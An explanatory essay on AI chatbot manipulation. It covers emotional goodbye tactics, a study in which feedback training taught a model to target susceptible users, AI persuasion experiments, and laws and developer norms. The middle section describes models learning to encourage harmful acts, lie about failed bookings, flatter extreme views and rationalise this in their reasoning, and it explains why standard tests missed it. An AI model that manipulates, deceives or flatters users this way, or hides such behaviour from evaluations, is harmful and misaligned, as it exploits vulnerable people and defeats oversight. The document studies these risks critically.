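All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one did. The reply that hinted at something unsaid drew almost 16 times as many messages as the neutral reply. (The paper reports this as "up to 14x" more messages, counting only the increase.) Curiosity explained part of this effect. After the other replies, people wrote more partly because they were angry, and some wrote back only to complain. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it, including one who reassured the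 chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

Guilt didn't explain any of the effects either, and the plea "I exist solely for you" was the least effective of the five. These results may not hold for the bereaved owner, because guilt usually depends on a closer relationship than the participants had after fifteen minutes with the chatbot. The curiosity hook didn't need a close relationship. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

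In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and judged the imaginary company behind it. They rated all five replies as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after the neutral reply and 70 after the guilt-inducing plea. It averaged 43 after the curiosity hook, so the tactic that kept people longest did not measurably increase their intention to leave.

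The hook is also harder to classify. It puts little pressure on users and doesn't make them feel guilty, so a rule against guilt trips would miss it. But it is trickery if the app has nothing to tell them, and its purpose is hidden if the app has held something back to delay them.

### Learning whom to manipulate

In that experiment, everyone in a given group got the same line, so nobody had to predict anything about the individual. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how a model can learn to single people out. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal OpenAI added before its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Other language models simulated the users and gave the ratings. The researchers repeatedly collected conversations and trained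 the model to produce more replies like the highly rated ones.

| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation | encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A booking fails, and the user can't see the error | claim that it succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | leave out the risks |
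| A user asks a political question | agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in most of these situations, and the harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds. At first, every simulated user was willing to reward harmful behaviour, which isn't realistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users susceptible. Their background information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background information didn't describe them as gullible.

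The general result doesn't depend on therapy or on this model. Suppose a harmful reply earns *h* points more than a good one from a susceptible user, and *c* points less from anyone else. If *p* is the probability that this user is susceptible, given everything in the conversation, training favours the harmful reply when

*p* · *h* > (1 − *p*) · *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*h* + *c*)

If *h* and *c* are equal, the threshold is 50%. A model that can't tell users apart has *p* = 2% for everybody, so it never chooses the harmful reply. Now suppose that 90% of susceptible users mention asking the chatbot about every decision, and only 1% of other users do. For someone who mentions it, *p* rises to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0098), or about 65%, and the model chooses the harmful reply. A clear enough cue can raise *p* above the threshold however rare susceptible users are.

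Inferring a user's state therefore makes this kind of targeting possible. A chatbot trained for the user's good could respond to the same cue by taking more care. The RLVER chatbot, by contrast, couldn't tell its users apart and became more willing to side with everyone. That is bad for some users, but it is easier to notice than harm to one person in fifty.

#### Why ordinary checks miss it

Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models. When only 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the model scored no differently from the original. The tests contained few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. To catch it, evaluators need to use conversations that resemble those in training and report results separately for vulnerable users.

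Adding standard safety data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the test scores. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to discourage people from taking the trip, which is harder to detect.

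When the researchers had a model reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. This could be a deliberate plan to manipulate or a rationalisation of what training had rewarded, and a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show how it chose its answer. Someone who checks the reasoning for bad intent might therefore find only claims that the advice helps the user.

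The same thing happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one model. But no real person gave any of the feedback, and the researchers call the setup for the advice task unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted harm when susceptible users reward it, but it doesn't measure how many real users would do so.

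### Strong influence without a detailed listener model

Political persuasion gives a better idea of how much AI can influence real people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system or a person, and rate it again. The table shows how many more points the AI systems moved people than various human persuaders did.

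| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against an AI held to human length and speed | 0.0 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Before the second contest, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

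The last row of the table suggests that the AI won by supplying more information, as instructed, and not by reading people better. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 51 words, with delays of about 92 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI could still respond to each person's objections, but its lead held across all ten policies and was significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, as one would expect if much the same approach works on most people.

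The advantage extended to behaviour in another experiment, where AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study in *Science*, tested personalisation directly. It used 19 models and 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants. Further training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. Personalisation and larger models had less effect.

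*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this study with one by Sandra Matz and colleagues, which found that AI-written messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Tailoring may matter more in a short appeal than in a conversation where the AI can supply a dozen facts.

Giving someone relevant facts is the standard example of rational persuasion, so a large effect isn't a sign of manipulation. But the 2025 study checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If the extra persuasion comes from impressive but false claims, it would be manipulation under the trickery accounts, at least if the persuader knew the claims were false or didn't care whether they were true.

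An AI system may therefore not need a detailed model of a person to influence them strongly. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that a system can send the most persuasive of many drafts. It could choose that draft by predicting how an average listener would react. Withholding personal data from a chatbot would make it harder to single out vulnerable people, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. But it would do little against tactics that work on almost everyone, such as the promise of "one more thing".

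### Safeguards

If manipulation depends on hidden influence, showing users what a system infers about them should help. The TalkTuner dashboard does this for attributes such as age and education, and a similar display could show the owner that the app has inferred she is lonely. But to understand the reply about leaving, she would also need to know what effect it was predicted to have on her and what the company rewards.

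People who notice an influence can't necessarily resist it. Readers recognised the curiosity hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, yet it was the most effective reply with people who were actually trying to leave. The two groups were different participants, and being in a conversation may make the tactic harder to notice. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

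Developers could also judge replies by what users endorse later, instead of by their immediate ratings. De Freitas and colleagues cite an experiment by Poruz Khambatta and others that compared recommendations based on what people tend to choose with those based on what they ideally want. The second kind got somewhat fewer clicks but left people feeling better off. This result is encouraging, though recommending content is simpler than comforting someone.

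Later feedback would catch some of the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found. A user who arrives at the airport without a ticket will know that the chatbot lied, but one whom it talked out of the trip may never find out that the booking failed. Waiting longer also gives a system more time to influence the person who will judge it. If an app has convinced the owner over several months that nobody else understands her, she may sincerely approve of every late night. The researchers tried training over longer conversations, but the training was too unstable to show whether manipulation would increase.

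#### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, combines several definitions of manipulation. It says that Claude shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and should appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. It also says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them. The sister's delay would meet these standards, but the app's reply about leaving would not.

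OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model must not steer users to serve its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. It also tells models to support users' relationships with other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

These documents state the companies' aims, but a model may still behave differently. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. Outsiders can hold a company to its published norms, but those norms apply only to that company's models. A companion app that builds on another model, or adds its own instructions and training, may behave quite differently.

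### Laws and standards

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies whether the distortion is the objective or only the effect, so a company can't defend itself just by saying it didn't intend it. But the technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the goodbye tactics fit the Act's concept of manipulation. They may be right about the technique, but another minute and a half of chat is hardly significant harm, though months of lost sleep and neglected friends might be.

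A second ban, which also requires significant harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, loneliness isn't a *specific* social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. The first ban may still cover systems that exploit loneliness.

The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but it defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as faces and voices. According to the guidelines, the ban covers inferring emotions from *how* someone types but not from what they write. A chatbot that detects stress in an employee's messages might therefore be legal, while a system that detects the same stress in a call handler's voice might be illegal.

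IEEE 7014-2024, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, is more directly about computational empathy. It sets out ethical considerations for "emulated empathy", meaning systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotional states, and it isn't limited to biometric data. The standard is voluntary, so a company that profits from making users feel guilty when they say goodbye can ignore it.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by violations can sue. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other ways of encouraging engagement, but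 legislators removed that restriction before the bill passed. The app could still ask the owner whether she is leaving it too, even after telling her that it is an AI.

China's rules on human-like AI services have been in effect since July 2026. The government's December 2025 draft dealt with goodbyes more directly than the European or Californian law. It would have required services that offer emotional companionship to provide an easy way out, not obstruct users who want to leave, and stop promptly when a user asked to exit by button or keyword. Under that wording, "You're leaving me too?" looks like a violation. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is a less clear case. It is polite and leaves the user free to go, but it kept people longest in the experiment.
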